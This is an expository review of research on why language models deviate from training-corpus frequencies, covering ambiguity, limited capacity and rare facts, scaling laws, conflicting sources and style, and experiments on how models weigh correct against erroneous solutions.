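In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) trained a small transformer on generated text in which each word depends only on the two before it, with probabilities counted from TinyStories. Among word pairs that occurred equally often, the model was less accurate for those with more varied continuations, and it consistently shifted probability to words that never follow the pair. Missing context can't explain these errors, because the model always sees the two words that determine the probabilities, so variety itself makes a distribution harder to learn.

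Models have difficulty matching corpus frequencies partly because they train on one observed word at a time. If ten continuations are equally common, training raises the probability of each only one time in ten. Zucchet and colleagues calculate that, in a simplified model of the last layer, the remaining KL divergence late in training is roughly proportional to the number of continuations. Even after the model reaches the right frequencies, each observed word still shifts its predictions, so they fluctuate around those frequencies unless the context has only one continuation.

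When Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer on the full distribution of next words for each word pair, instead of on single sampled words, its predictions improved for contexts with several possible continuations and barely changed for those with only one. Longer vectors in the final layer had a similar effect. Varied distributions also take up more of a model's capacity, leaving less for everything else it has to store.

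LeBrun and colleagues had found the opposite, that their models did worse on languages with lower entropy, meaning less variety. The difference may arise because they compared whole sentences of equal true probability, and a sentence with a given low probability is longer or more unusual in a language with little variety than in a varied one.

The relation between variety and difficulty may also reverse at the extreme. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) kept four trained models fixed and searched for inputs that would make them output a chosen distribution. Distributions with very low or very high entropy were easier to produce than those in between. Models with random parameters showed the same pattern, so it doesn't come from pretraining. But most of the targets were artificial, and natural contexts rarely come near the upper extreme, where almost every token is equally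 likely.

The true distribution of natural text is unknown, so Zucchet and colleagues used a larger model's predictions in its place. They compared the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with the 13-billion-parameter version, and estimated how often each context occurred by counting similar contexts. Among contexts with the same estimated frequency, the smaller model's predictions were again further from the larger model's where the larger model predicted more varied continuations. This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial language, because the larger model presumably has the same kind of error.

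## Limited capacity and what a model leaves out

A language model can't store its whole corpus. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that transformers hold between 2 and 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, where one bit distinguishes between two equally likely options. At 3.6 bits per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or a tenth of a bit for each of its 15 trillion training tokens. A single fact can require far more. For example, if we know only that a university opened between 1500 and 2025, specifying the year takes about 9 bits.

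A model with limited capacity can't match the corpus frequencies in every context, so some of its predictions are poor. Errors in common contexts add more to the training loss, so when the same parameters can't fit every context well, how often each one occurs helps determine which ones the model fits.

### Frequency times loss saved

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, work out the best choice for a simplified model that learns several tasks at once. Each task has many features, meaning patterns that help to predict it, and the model has room for a fixed number of them. The lowest average loss comes from keeping the features with the highest utility:

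utility = frequency of the task × loss the feature saves when the task occurs

Suppose task A makes up 90 percent of the data and task B 10 percent. In both tasks, the best feature saves 1 unit of loss per occurrence, the next 1/4, the next 1/9 and so on. A's first two features have utilities of 0.9 and 0.225, and B's first has 0.1, so a model with room for two features learns A's first two. B's first feature would save four times as much per occurrence as A's second, but B occurs only a ninth as often. If the model had room for a third feature, A's third and B's first would be tied, because both have a utility of 0.1.

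| Room for | Features for A | Features for B | Share of A's avoidable loss saved | Share of B's avoidable loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 1 | 0 | 61% | 0% |
| 2 features | 2 | 0 | 76% | 0% |
| 4 features | 3 | 1 | 83% | 61% |
| 8 features | 6 | 2 | 91% | 76% |
| 12 features | 9 | 3 | 94% | 83% |

The model with two features predicts A fairly well but has learned nothing about B. If limited capacity blurred the whole poll evenly, the last two columns would agree.

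The model also begins to represent B abruptly as B's share rises. With room for two features and a B share of 19 percent, it represents none of B's features, because A's second feature has a utility of 0.2025, which is higher than that of B's first. At 21 percent, B's first feature has the higher utility and replaces A's second, and the fraction of B's avoidable loss that the model eliminates jumps from zero to 61 percent.

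Huang and colleagues prove the rule for linear regression tasks that have no features in common, and the losses of small networks trained on 32 such tasks matched it. Different kinds of text do have features in common, so most of what a model learns from common text, such as grammar, also helps with rare text in the same language. A model is therefore unlikely to leave out a rare document completely, but it can leave out the facts and habits peculiar to that document.

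### Biographies mixed into web text

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for such thresholds in real language models. They invented 320,000 people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They used a program to turn these details into sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is St. Louis, MO", varying the wording and order. They then mixed the biographies with educational web text and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. To test recall, they gave each model the start of a sentence and checked whether it produced exactly the right ending.

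| Biographies' share of the training text | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Random guessing among the possible values would also score 0.4 percent. More training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended the run with a 20 percent share to 512 billion tokens. By then the model had seen each biography about 3,000 times, but recall was still close to zero.

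The model had room for the biographies. In another comparison, Gu and colleagues made biographies 20, 40 and 80 percent of the training text and adjusted the length of training so that every model saw each biography equally often. Only the amount of other text differed, yet recall was 0.5, 39.7 and 87.1 percent, respectively. Unrelated text can leave a model with limited capacity unable to complete "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is" correctly, even though it has no effect on the best prediction when capacity is unlimited.

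Deleting biographies from the training data can even increase the number a model learns. A model with 410 million parameters recalled 0.4 percent of the facts when 1.28 million biographies made up 20 percent of its training data. Gu and colleagues then kept only 56.25 percent of the biographies but held their share of the data at 20 percent. Each remaining biography appeared more often, and recall rose to 39.8 percent. When they kept 62.5 percent, recall was only 1.2 percent.

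These experiments can't show whether a model would never learn the biographies or would take impractically long to do so. As the share falls, the training needed to reach a given recall grows at least exponentially in the inverse of the share, so the distinction makes little practical difference to a developer.

### The knapsack explanation

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items with the most value for the space they use. The space is the model's capacity, and an item's value is how much it reduces average loss.

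Suppose a fact accounts for a fraction f of the positions in the training text. Each bit of capacity spent on it lowers the average loss by f bits, and a bit spent on another equally common fact is worth the same. Web text has diminishing returns, because the most useful patterns come first. If its loss falls with capacity M as C + k/M^α, where C, k and α are constants, one more bit of capacity saves about αk/M^(α+1). A small model gains more by spending that bit on web text. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns there, so at some size the gain from web text drops below f and the fact becomes worth storing. Setting the two gains equal gives

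threshold frequency ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

All the invented biographies were equally common, so they became worth storing at nearly the same point, which explains the sudden jump in recall.

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues made 10,000 biographies, which appeared at widely varying frequencies and together formed 1 percent of the training text. For each model size, they found the frequency below which recall dropped under 80 percent. They measured an exponent of 1.152, compared with the 1.283 that the formula predicted from how the loss on web text fell with model size. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large learns facts about 14 times as rare.

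The Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models showed a similar pattern on questions about real people and things. Counting how often each fact occurs in the training text was impractical, so page views of the matching Wikipedia articles were used as a substitute. Larger models could answer reliably about less popular subjects, although the effect of size varied between model families. In real text, facts differ in frequency and difficulty, so each has its own threshold for being learned, and a model rarely gains or loses all the facts from a source at once.

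In this account, a model that leaves out rare facts may have the lowest average loss possible for its size, so the omissions are not training errors. Developers who want those facts in a small model have to make them more frequent in the training data, by changing the mixture weights or repeating the facts in different words, or accept worse predictions elsewhere.

### How common text overwrites rare text

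Huang and colleagues propose how training could lead to the same choice without calculating utilities or solving a knapsack problem. Training makes small corrections to the model's parameters after each batch. When a rare task appears in a batch, the correction shifts the parameters towards it. The batches that follow contain mostly common text, and in a small model their corrections change the same parameters and undo the shift before the rare task appears again.

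A larger model can fit the common text more closely. Where its predictions already match the frequencies in that text, the corrections from common text largely cancel out, so the shift produced by an example of a rare task remains until the next example adds to it.

To test this in language models, they trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens and inserted two artificial tasks into the text. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden ordering of 100 tokens, and the other was to add two tokens as if they were numbers on a clock face. Half of the 10,000 possible problems in each task never appeared in training, so a model could solve them only by learning the underlying rule. The problems that did appear ranged in frequency from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at frequencies where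 the smaller ones failed, and they solved the unseen problems too.

Two further measurements support the proposed mechanism:

- Huang and colleagues kept the total number of problems fixed but inserted them in clumps, for example 100 problems every 100 batches instead of one in each. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task, as we would expect if the model forgets in between.
- They compared the corrections from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the comparison task, looking only at the neurons most involved in it. A cosine similarity of 0 means that the two are unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model it averaged 0.00008 and varied little. In the 20-million-parameter model it averaged 0.10 and swung widely from batch to batch, so ordinary text kept disturbing the task.

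The second measurement covers one task and one layer of the network. Huang and colleagues present their account as complementary to others, such as the explanation that larger models learn more from each example.

### The scaling law

Developers can predict how the average loss falls as models and corpora grow. A widely used formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model named Chinchilla:

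loss = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and corpus become. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last term is the loss added by limited training. The published fit has E = 1.69, a = 406.4, b = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the two reducible terms are 0.08 and 0.16.

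With the same values, a model with 1 billion parameters has a size term of 0.35, so even with unlimited text its loss would be further above the irreducible loss than Chinchilla's is. Huang and colleagues use a general version of this argument to conclude that larger models learn things that smaller ones would not learn however long they trained, though they note that the formula may not hold for unlimited data.

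Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, interpret the reducible part of the loss as the average KL divergence of the model's predictions from the population distribution. This interpretation requires the irreducible part, E, to equal the entropy of that distribution, which holds if an unlimited transformer with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly.

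E is also hard to estimate. Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful value for language from the largest models of 2020. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) used the losses of 77 public models and could only narrow E to between 0.26 and 0.33 nats per byte of text. A lower true value would mean that every model is further from the population distribution.

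The other constants are also uncertain. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data behind the Chinchilla formula and found that the published values fit the data poorly, partly because of rounding, so the figures above are only illustrations. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of published training results and found, for each set, formulas that matched the observed losses at least as well as the standard fit but gave different predictions for larger models. The formulas' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

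Even an exact scaling law would give only the average loss. Suppose a model doesn't know a founding year and spreads its prediction evenly over 500 possible years. It loses 6.2 nats each time the year comes up. If that happens once in a million tokens, the missing fact adds 0.0000062 to the average loss, which is far too little to notice. A reducible loss of 0.25 could come from slightly wrong predictions everywhere or from a great many missing facts, and the formula doesn't distinguish between the two.

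### What the model outputs instead

A model that has left out a fact must still assign probabilities to the possible answers. It gets the lowest loss by predicting how often each answer occurs in the broader class the case belongs to.

The failed models in Gu and colleagues' experiment did roughly this. At a 20 percent share, the 70-million-parameter model gave the right birth city 0.63 percent of the time, close to the 0.5 percent expected from guessing at random among the cities in the biographies. A 410-million-parameter model trained only on web text scored zero. So the failed models had learned from the biographies which answers were possible, but not which answer belonged to which person.

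Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed the same state as a stage of training. They trained a model with 44 million parameters, also on invented biographies. Its loss on the personal details fell quickly to the entropy of the overall distribution of birthplaces, employers and so on, which is the lowest loss possible without information about individuals. The loss stayed there for a period roughly proportional to the number of people before the model started to connect names with details.

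When a model leaves out a fact, sampling its answers repeatedly may not show how often the corpus gives each answer. Suppose a corpus states ten times that an obscure British engineer was born in Hull and never says otherwise. The corpus conditional distribution gives Hull a probability of 1. A model that has not retained the fact might give London 15 percent and Hull 0.5 percent, because those are the shares among British engineers in general. Someone who asks it 100 times will get a variety of cities and may conclude that the sources disagree, even though every source gives Hull. Similarly, a model asked about the views of a small religious community could give those of a larger one.

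Good calibration doesn't rule this out. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed rates, so that 70 percent of the predictions it makes at 70 percent come true. As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a model that ignored the context and always predicted the overall frequency of each token would be perfectly calibrated. The model in the Hull example could likewise give accurate probabilities for British engineers as a group without having any information about this one.

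The model does not always fall back on such a cautious spread. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues found that as soon as their model began to learn about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who had never appeared in its training text. A confident answer about an obscure person is therefore poor evidence that the corpus contained that answer.

### Do the largest models leave less out?

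Most of these experiments used models far smaller than current ones. Gu and colleagues also found thresholds in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but trained them on only 1 to 2 billion tokens. Huang and colleagues stopped at 4 billion parameters and did not test models trained for much longer than usual. If the exponent of 1.152 held from 70 million to 1 trillion parameters, the threshold frequency would fall by a factor of about 60,000. A share of 25 percent therefore can't be used to estimate what a large model needs, but under the formula a large model would still learn nothing below some frequency.

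Li's results on much larger models agree with that. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of parameters doubled. At the most obscure level, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name a computer scientist's field and one real work, coauthor or employer if the scientist had 10 to 50 citations. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although smaller models have quickly caught up with larger ones on reasoning tests. The link between size and accuracy may look more consistent than it is, because Li removed questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one did not.

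A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave the model the article's text up to the fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without the article's text or time to reason first, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Reasoning before answering recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly.

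These models stored popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points. A model can therefore answer wrongly about a rare fact even when it has stored the information. The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the criteria. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if the model correctly answered all four versions of a question, two of which asked for the fact in reverse.

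Calderon and colleagues' high storage figures are compatible with Li's low scores on obscure researchers, because Wikipedia is far from the rarest material in a corpus. Chinchilla's training, for instance, went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered only about a fifth of the available news text. Other sites also copy and paraphrase Wikipedia articles, so even an obscure fact from Wikipedia may be well above the threshold for a very large model, while a detail that appears once on a personal web page lacks this repetition.

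## When sources disagree: majority, style and learnable error

Repetition helps a model retain a claim, but sources often repeat conflicting claims. Forum users may mostly give one answer to a question while encyclopedias give another. The training target depends on the context, which usually contains clues about the kind of source the text comes from, so the optimal model need not follow the majority of the whole corpus.

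### The context determines which sources count

Suppose each document belongs to one kind of source, s. The corpus conditional distribution is then a weighted sum over sources:

p(x | c) = Σ P(s | c) × p(x | c, s)

Here P(s | c) is the share of the context's occurrences that lie in source s, and p(x | c, s) is the share of the occurrences in s that token x follows. The formula only groups the counts by source, so the target is unchanged. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) write the distribution of training text as a sum of this kind and show that a model can reach the lowest loss only if its predictions change as the context reveals the source.

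Suppose a question has two answers, A and B. Forums supply 80 percent of its occurrences and answer A 60 percent of the time. Encyclopedias supply the other 20 percent and answer A only 5 percent of the time. When the context is the question alone, the target for A is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49

Now put some formal text before the question, which makes an encyclopedia 90 percent likely. If this text affects the answer only by indicating the source, the target for A becomes

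0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.105

When a prompt's slang makes it 95 percent likely that the text comes from a forum, the target probability of A is 57 percent, so A is the more common answer. Two people can therefore ask the same question in different styles and get different majority answers, both of which correctly reflect the same corpus.

Raising the probability that the text comes from an encyclopedia from 20 to 90 percent takes strong evidence. The formal text must precede the question 36 times as often in encyclopedias as in forums. Several weak cues can have nearly the same effect, since five independent cues, each twice as common in encyclopedias, multiply the odds by 32 and bring the probability to 89 percent. The developers' mixture weights set the starting odds.

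Some cues identify a source immediately. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on artificial texts, half of them about Mr. Dursley from the Harry Potter books and half about Mr. Wonka from *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. The models predicted the name with low confidence after the first "Mr." in a text but with high confidence after later instances of "Mr."

Sources that use the same words in different proportions are harder to tell apart. Riechers and colleagues modeled this case with flips of coins that have different biases. With three coins that land heads 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time, a single head raises the best prediction for another head from 50 to 58 percent, even if the coin being flipped is fair. With a great many coins, the extra loss from not knowing which coin is being flipped roughly halves each time the number of flips doubles. A model would likewise need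 a long context to distinguish two groups of writers who share a vocabulary but hold different opinions.

### How models recognize sources

Developers seldom tell a model where a document came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that models train on unlabeled documents in no particular order, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. A rumor written like an encyclopedia entry could therefore pass as one.

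*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tests what happens when developers do supply the source. Models learned more from the same amount of text when each document came with its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org. Short topic labels written by another model helped about as much. The paper suggests that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or may only organize the text better, without any information about quality.

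The truth of earlier statements can also be a cue. In the simplified corpus of *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The small model in that study first memorized individual facts and only much later learned to separate true statements from false ones. This ability makes the next statement more likely to match the earlier ones, whether they are true or false, so it doesn't favor truth in general.

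### Newspapers against novels

All these shifts are part of the target, so they aren't evidence that a model departs from corpus frequencies. To detect a departure, researchers have to make conflicting claims equally frequent in the corpus and test the model in a context that favors neither source.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, came close to this. They invented 1,000 people and gave each of them two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birth dates and employers. Five biographies in one style stated the first set, and five in another style stated the second. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these biographies and compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain sentences stating each version.

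| Styles in conflict | Pairs in which the first style's version was more probable |
|---|---|
| Newspapers against novels | 63.9% |
| Scientific reports against novels | 61.8% |
| Newspapers against social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling against poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspapers against scientific reports | 50.3% |

The model favored the newspapers' version over the novels' in 80.1 percent of pairs for birth dates but only 55.0 percent for employers. If it had only counted biographies, both figures would be close to 50 percent.

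Li and colleagues also wrote test sentences in the style of a novel. By the mixture formula, this context should favor the facts from the novels, but the newspapers' version still won in 64.8 percent of pairs. Recognizing the source of the test sentence therefore can't explain the result. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with size in the Pythia models, reaching 77.3 percent of pairs at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models also showed this preference, at 57.2 and 60.1 percent.

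These percentages measure how often each version won, not by how much. If the model gave the newspapers' version a probability of 51 percent in the pairs where that version won and 49 percent in the rest, the average would be 50.3 percent, almost exactly the corpus frequency. So the experiment shows that the probabilities move in a consistent direction, but not how far.

A later study suggests that the losing version keeps some probability. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained GPT-2 XL on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed on one fact. They estimated what the model would predict if it stopped at each of its 48 layers. In a model trained without the conflicting versions, uncertainty about the next token kept falling towards zero. In the model trained on both, it rose again in the last eight layers as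 probability moved to the competing answers.

### Trust learned from agreement

Li and colleagues suggest that a model favors newspapers because, in the pretraining corpus, claims in newspapers agree with other text more often than claims in novels do. A model that has learned this can lower its loss by relying more on newspapers.

To test the idea, the researchers invented newspapers and placed their names at the start of the biographies. For some people, extra biographies in a neutral style supported one group of newspapers more often than the other. Other people had only one biography from each group. When the extra support was equal, the model had almost no preference between the groups. As the support became more lopsided, the model increasingly favored the better-supported group, even for people with only one biography from each group. The same happened when the groups differed only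 in whether the issue number was above or below 1,000.

This kind of training could also undo the preference for newspapers over novels. The preference disappeared when neutral biographies supported both styles equally, and it reversed when nine biographies supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers. Formal style evidently helps a claim only when formal text agrees with the rest of the corpus.

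Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found a similar effect across two rounds of training. They wrote questions and answers about famous people but replaced the names with random aliases. Separate statements linked aliases to names, and each began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the other never did. In the second round, the model saw statements about new aliases, each with one of the two tags, but no related questions. When it then answered questions about the new aliases, it relied more on the statements with the reliable tag.

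The difference was small but statistically clear, and larger in bigger models. The loss on the two kinds of statement was almost identical, so text that is equally frequent and equally well fitted can still affect a model's answers differently. Puzzlingly, when Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did even better on statements with a tag it had never seen. Training may have taught it to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

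Models treat conflicting sources in a prompt similarly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models and found that they favored information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Repetition can outweigh credibility here too, although repetition within a prompt is not the same as frequency in training.

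### The frequency-matching baseline

Style and source are only indirect signs of whether a claim is correct. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, kept both constant and varied only the kind of error. In the main experiment, the training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems, such as expanding an expression or finding a derivative. Each appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on this text and measured how much probability they gave to the correct solution.

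Any such measurement needs a frequency-matching baseline, which is the score a model would get if it only reproduced training frequencies. The usual test compares the correct solution with a single wrong one, so this baseline can be much higher than 50 percent even though half of the solutions are correct.

Suppose the error in a problem can take 12 forms, the average in the main experiment, and a model has learned that half of all solutions are wrong but can't predict which error will appear. It gives the correct solution a probability of 50 percent and each wrong one about 4 percent. The correct solution is 12 times as probable as any single wrong one, so it ranks higher in every comparison, even though the model gives correct and wrong solutions the same total probability. With more possible errors, the ratio would be larger.

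Krestnikov therefore added up all the wrong solutions that the error-generating program could have written for a problem:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(wrong)]

The baseline for this share is 50 percent, however many forms the error can take. A model that has memorized the particular error in its training text scores 50 percent, and so does one that spreads the same total probability over all 12 forms.

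Li and colleagues' biographies avoid this problem because each fact has only two versions. Many other studies of conflicting data compare the correct answer with only one of many possible wrong answers, so their results could overstate how strongly models favor the truth.

### Random errors and a consistent false rule

In one version of the training text, each wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. The table gives the probability share of the correct solution.

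| Parameters | Random errors, against all possible errors | Random errors, against the one in the training text | One false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 65.5% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 77.6% | 48.8% |

When the errors are random, models with 86 million parameters assign the correct solution 59.0 percent of the probability, nine points above the baseline. Comparing the correct solution only with the error in the training text triples its apparent advantage to 27.6 points. On the most common measure, the percentage of comparisons that the correct solution wins, the same models score 87.4 percent.

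The correct solution had no advantage at any size when the false solutions all followed one rule. The false solutions were slightly shorter on average, which made them a little more probable. When both solutions had the same length, the correct one's share was 49.3 percent at the largest size. A model trained equally on correct algebra and one consistent mistake therefore gives the two nearly equal probability, matching their frequencies in the training data.

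Small models assign some probability to wrong solutions that never occurred in the training data, and adding up all the possible errors includes this probability, which lowers the correct solution's share. The low figures for the smaller models therefore don't mean that they favor random errors. Krestnikov measured the effect with 18 possible errors in models trained only on correct solutions. The correct solution's share should have been 100 percent, but it was 99.7 percent at 86 million parameters and 64.1 percent at 3.5 million.

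In a second set of texts, each problem appeared with either a correct or a wrong solution. The result at 86 million parameters was almost the same, 59.4 percent. With this set, the advantage over random errors was already visible at 12 million parameters.

### When wrong answers outnumber the correct one

Krestnikov also trained models with 86 million parameters on text that contained one, two or four different random errors for each correct solution. With four errors, the correct solution is one of five, so the baseline is 20 percent.

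| Wrong solutions per correct one | Frequency-matching baseline | Share of the correct solution | Share when all solutions have equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

The figure for one error is below 59.0 percent because this comparison included problems that the main one left out. The correct solution's share falls as errors become more common, but its advantage over the baseline doesn't shrink. Krestnikov doesn't conclude that the advantage grows, because the advantage changes much less among solutions of equal length. With four errors per problem, a solution sampled from these options would still be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

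Frequency has a much stronger effect when the errors are consistent. The smallest model assigned the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72 percent of pairs when 60 percent of the training solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 percent of pairs when 80 percent did. Each problem here has only one possible false solution, so the number of possible errors can't inflate these figures.

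### Errors the model can predict

The random errors are harder to predict than those produced by the single false rule, and they also have more possible forms. To separate these two differences, Krestnikov scored every model against the same list of about 17 possible errors per problem and changed only how the errors in the training text were chosen from that list.

In one version, the last digit of a number in the problem selected one of ten fixed amounts, which the program added to the correct product to make the error. A model could learn this pattern and predict the wrong answer to a new problem. In other versions, the amount depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, or on a formula that none of the models learned. The table gives the correct solution's share on new problems, again with a baseline of about 50 percent.

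| How the training text chose the error | 474 million parameters | 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| By a formula the models did not learn | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| By the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% | not tested |
| By the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% | not tested |
| By the last digit of one number | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| One false rule, scored against that rule only | 49.9% | 49.3% |

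When the error followed a formula the models could learn, the correct solution lost its advantage and fell about seven points below the baseline. A formula they couldn't learn had almost the same effect as choosing the error at random, even though it also determined the error completely. Whether the model can predict an error therefore matters more than whether a rule produced it.

The correct solution was still more probable than the error that the digit selected, with 65.1 percent of the probability shared by the two at 474 million parameters. Together, the two results imply that the correct solution had roughly 43 percent of the total probability, the selected error 24 percent and all the other errors on the list about 32 percent. The model had learned the pattern only partly, since a perfect frequency matcher would have divided the probability evenly between the correct solution and the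 selected error. Krestnikov notes that the correct solution's low share may reflect less confidence in it rather than a shift towards the false pattern, and the saved results aren't enough to tell which.

### The withdrawn claims about compression

The word "compression" in the paper's title refers to the older idea that a model with a lower loss can encode a text in fewer bits, so training favors short descriptions of the text. The correct rules of algebra are short and explain half of the solutions. Random errors have no short description and must be memorized one by one, while a consistent false rule is about as short as the correct one. On this account, a model favors truth because truth takes fewer bits to encode, and it should favor truth more strongly as the false system gets more complicated.

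Krestnikov's first version claimed to have found this pattern, but the current version withdraws the claim. In one experiment, each wrong solution followed a false rule picked at random from a set. The correct solution won 47.0 percent of comparisons when the set had one rule and 79.1 percent when it had two. But its share against all possible errors stayed almost the same, at 47.9 and 47.8 percent. The apparent preference for the correct solution came entirely from splitting the false probability between two answers.

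The other experiment used a single false rule that added a number from a table to the first product in a calculation. A longer table takes more information to describe. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution's share of the probability rose from 55.6 to 71.8 percent when compared only with the error in the training text, as the compression account predicts. When compared with all the errors the table could produce, its share fell from 55.6 to 51.3 percent. The models had not fully learned the longer tables, so they spread the probability they gave to errors over many entries.

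Krestnikov withdraws two further claims. One was that models give consistent errors less than an even share because false rules produce simpler text, which turned out to be an effect of length. The other was that models of every size prefer correct answers. Krestnikov keeps compression as a motivation and a possible interpretation.

The table experiment also produced an exception to the main finding. A false rule with a single-entry table is perfectly consistent and allows only one wrong solution, yet the correct solution had 55.6 percent at 86 million parameters and 62.6 percent at 3.5 million. This rule corrupted only the first multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference. Evidently, an error can be consistent and still get less than its full share.

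### Mislabeled cats

Researchers had seen frequency matching in image classifiers several years earlier. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) took 50,000 small photographs labeled as animals or objects and changed the label of 30 percent of the cats to "object." They then trained a neural network on the photographs until it reproduced every label, including the wrong ones.

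Since 70 percent of the cats in the training data still had the right label, the best single guess for any cat was "animal". The trained network labeled most other animals correctly but called about 30 percent of new cats objects, as if it drew each cat's label at random from the training frequencies for cats. It did this even though none of the labels distinguished cats from other animals. A network that averaged out the noise would have made almost no errors on new photographs.

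Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of this result for a much simpler method, which copies the label of the most similar training image. If 30 percent of the cats in the training set are mislabeled, a new cat's closest match will be mislabeled about 30 percent of the time, and more data doesn't fix this. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) reports a follow-up experiment in which more label noise led to more errors on new images, and the error rate leveled off above zero as the training set grew.

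The comparison with language models is limited because these classifiers fitted their training labels perfectly, which a language model can't do with a large corpus, and because the experiments looked only at the chosen label rather than at probabilities. But the cat example helps explain what "unpredictable" means in Krestnikov's results. The network couldn't predict which cats would be mislabeled, but the wrong label was always "object". Similarly, a model trained on one false rule can't predict whether the next solution will be false, but it can predict what a false solution would look like. Both kinds of error kept roughly their full share. The errors that lost probability in Krestnikov's experiments were those whose content the model couldn't predict.

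### Do models filter out errors?

Krestnikov's results allow two readings. The more optimistic one is that training partly filters out error, because the model gives the correct solution more probability than its frequency justifies, even when random errors outnumber it four to one. The narrower one is that training filters out only what the model can't predict, and a correct answer benefits because, unlike a random error, it follows from the problem.

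Most of the studies that seem to support the optimistic reading measure accuracy, and a frequency-matching model can be very accurate. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 addition problems, 5 percent of which had random wrong answers. The models eventually memorized the wrong answers but still solved new problems almost perfectly. Early in training, they even predicted the correct answers to the mislabeled problems. Yet a model that assigned 95 percent probability to the correct answer and spread the other 5 percent over wrong ones would pass the same tests, because its most probable answer would always be correct.

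*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* takes this much further.

That paper (2025) reports that models trained to add long numbers stayed accurate even when up to 80 percent of the answers in one stage of training were random. This too is compatible with frequency matching, because the wrong answers were scattered over so many possibilities that the correct answer was still the most common one for any problem. The models' own mistakes did more harm than random errors at a similar rate, presumably because those mistakes follow patterns that a model can learn.

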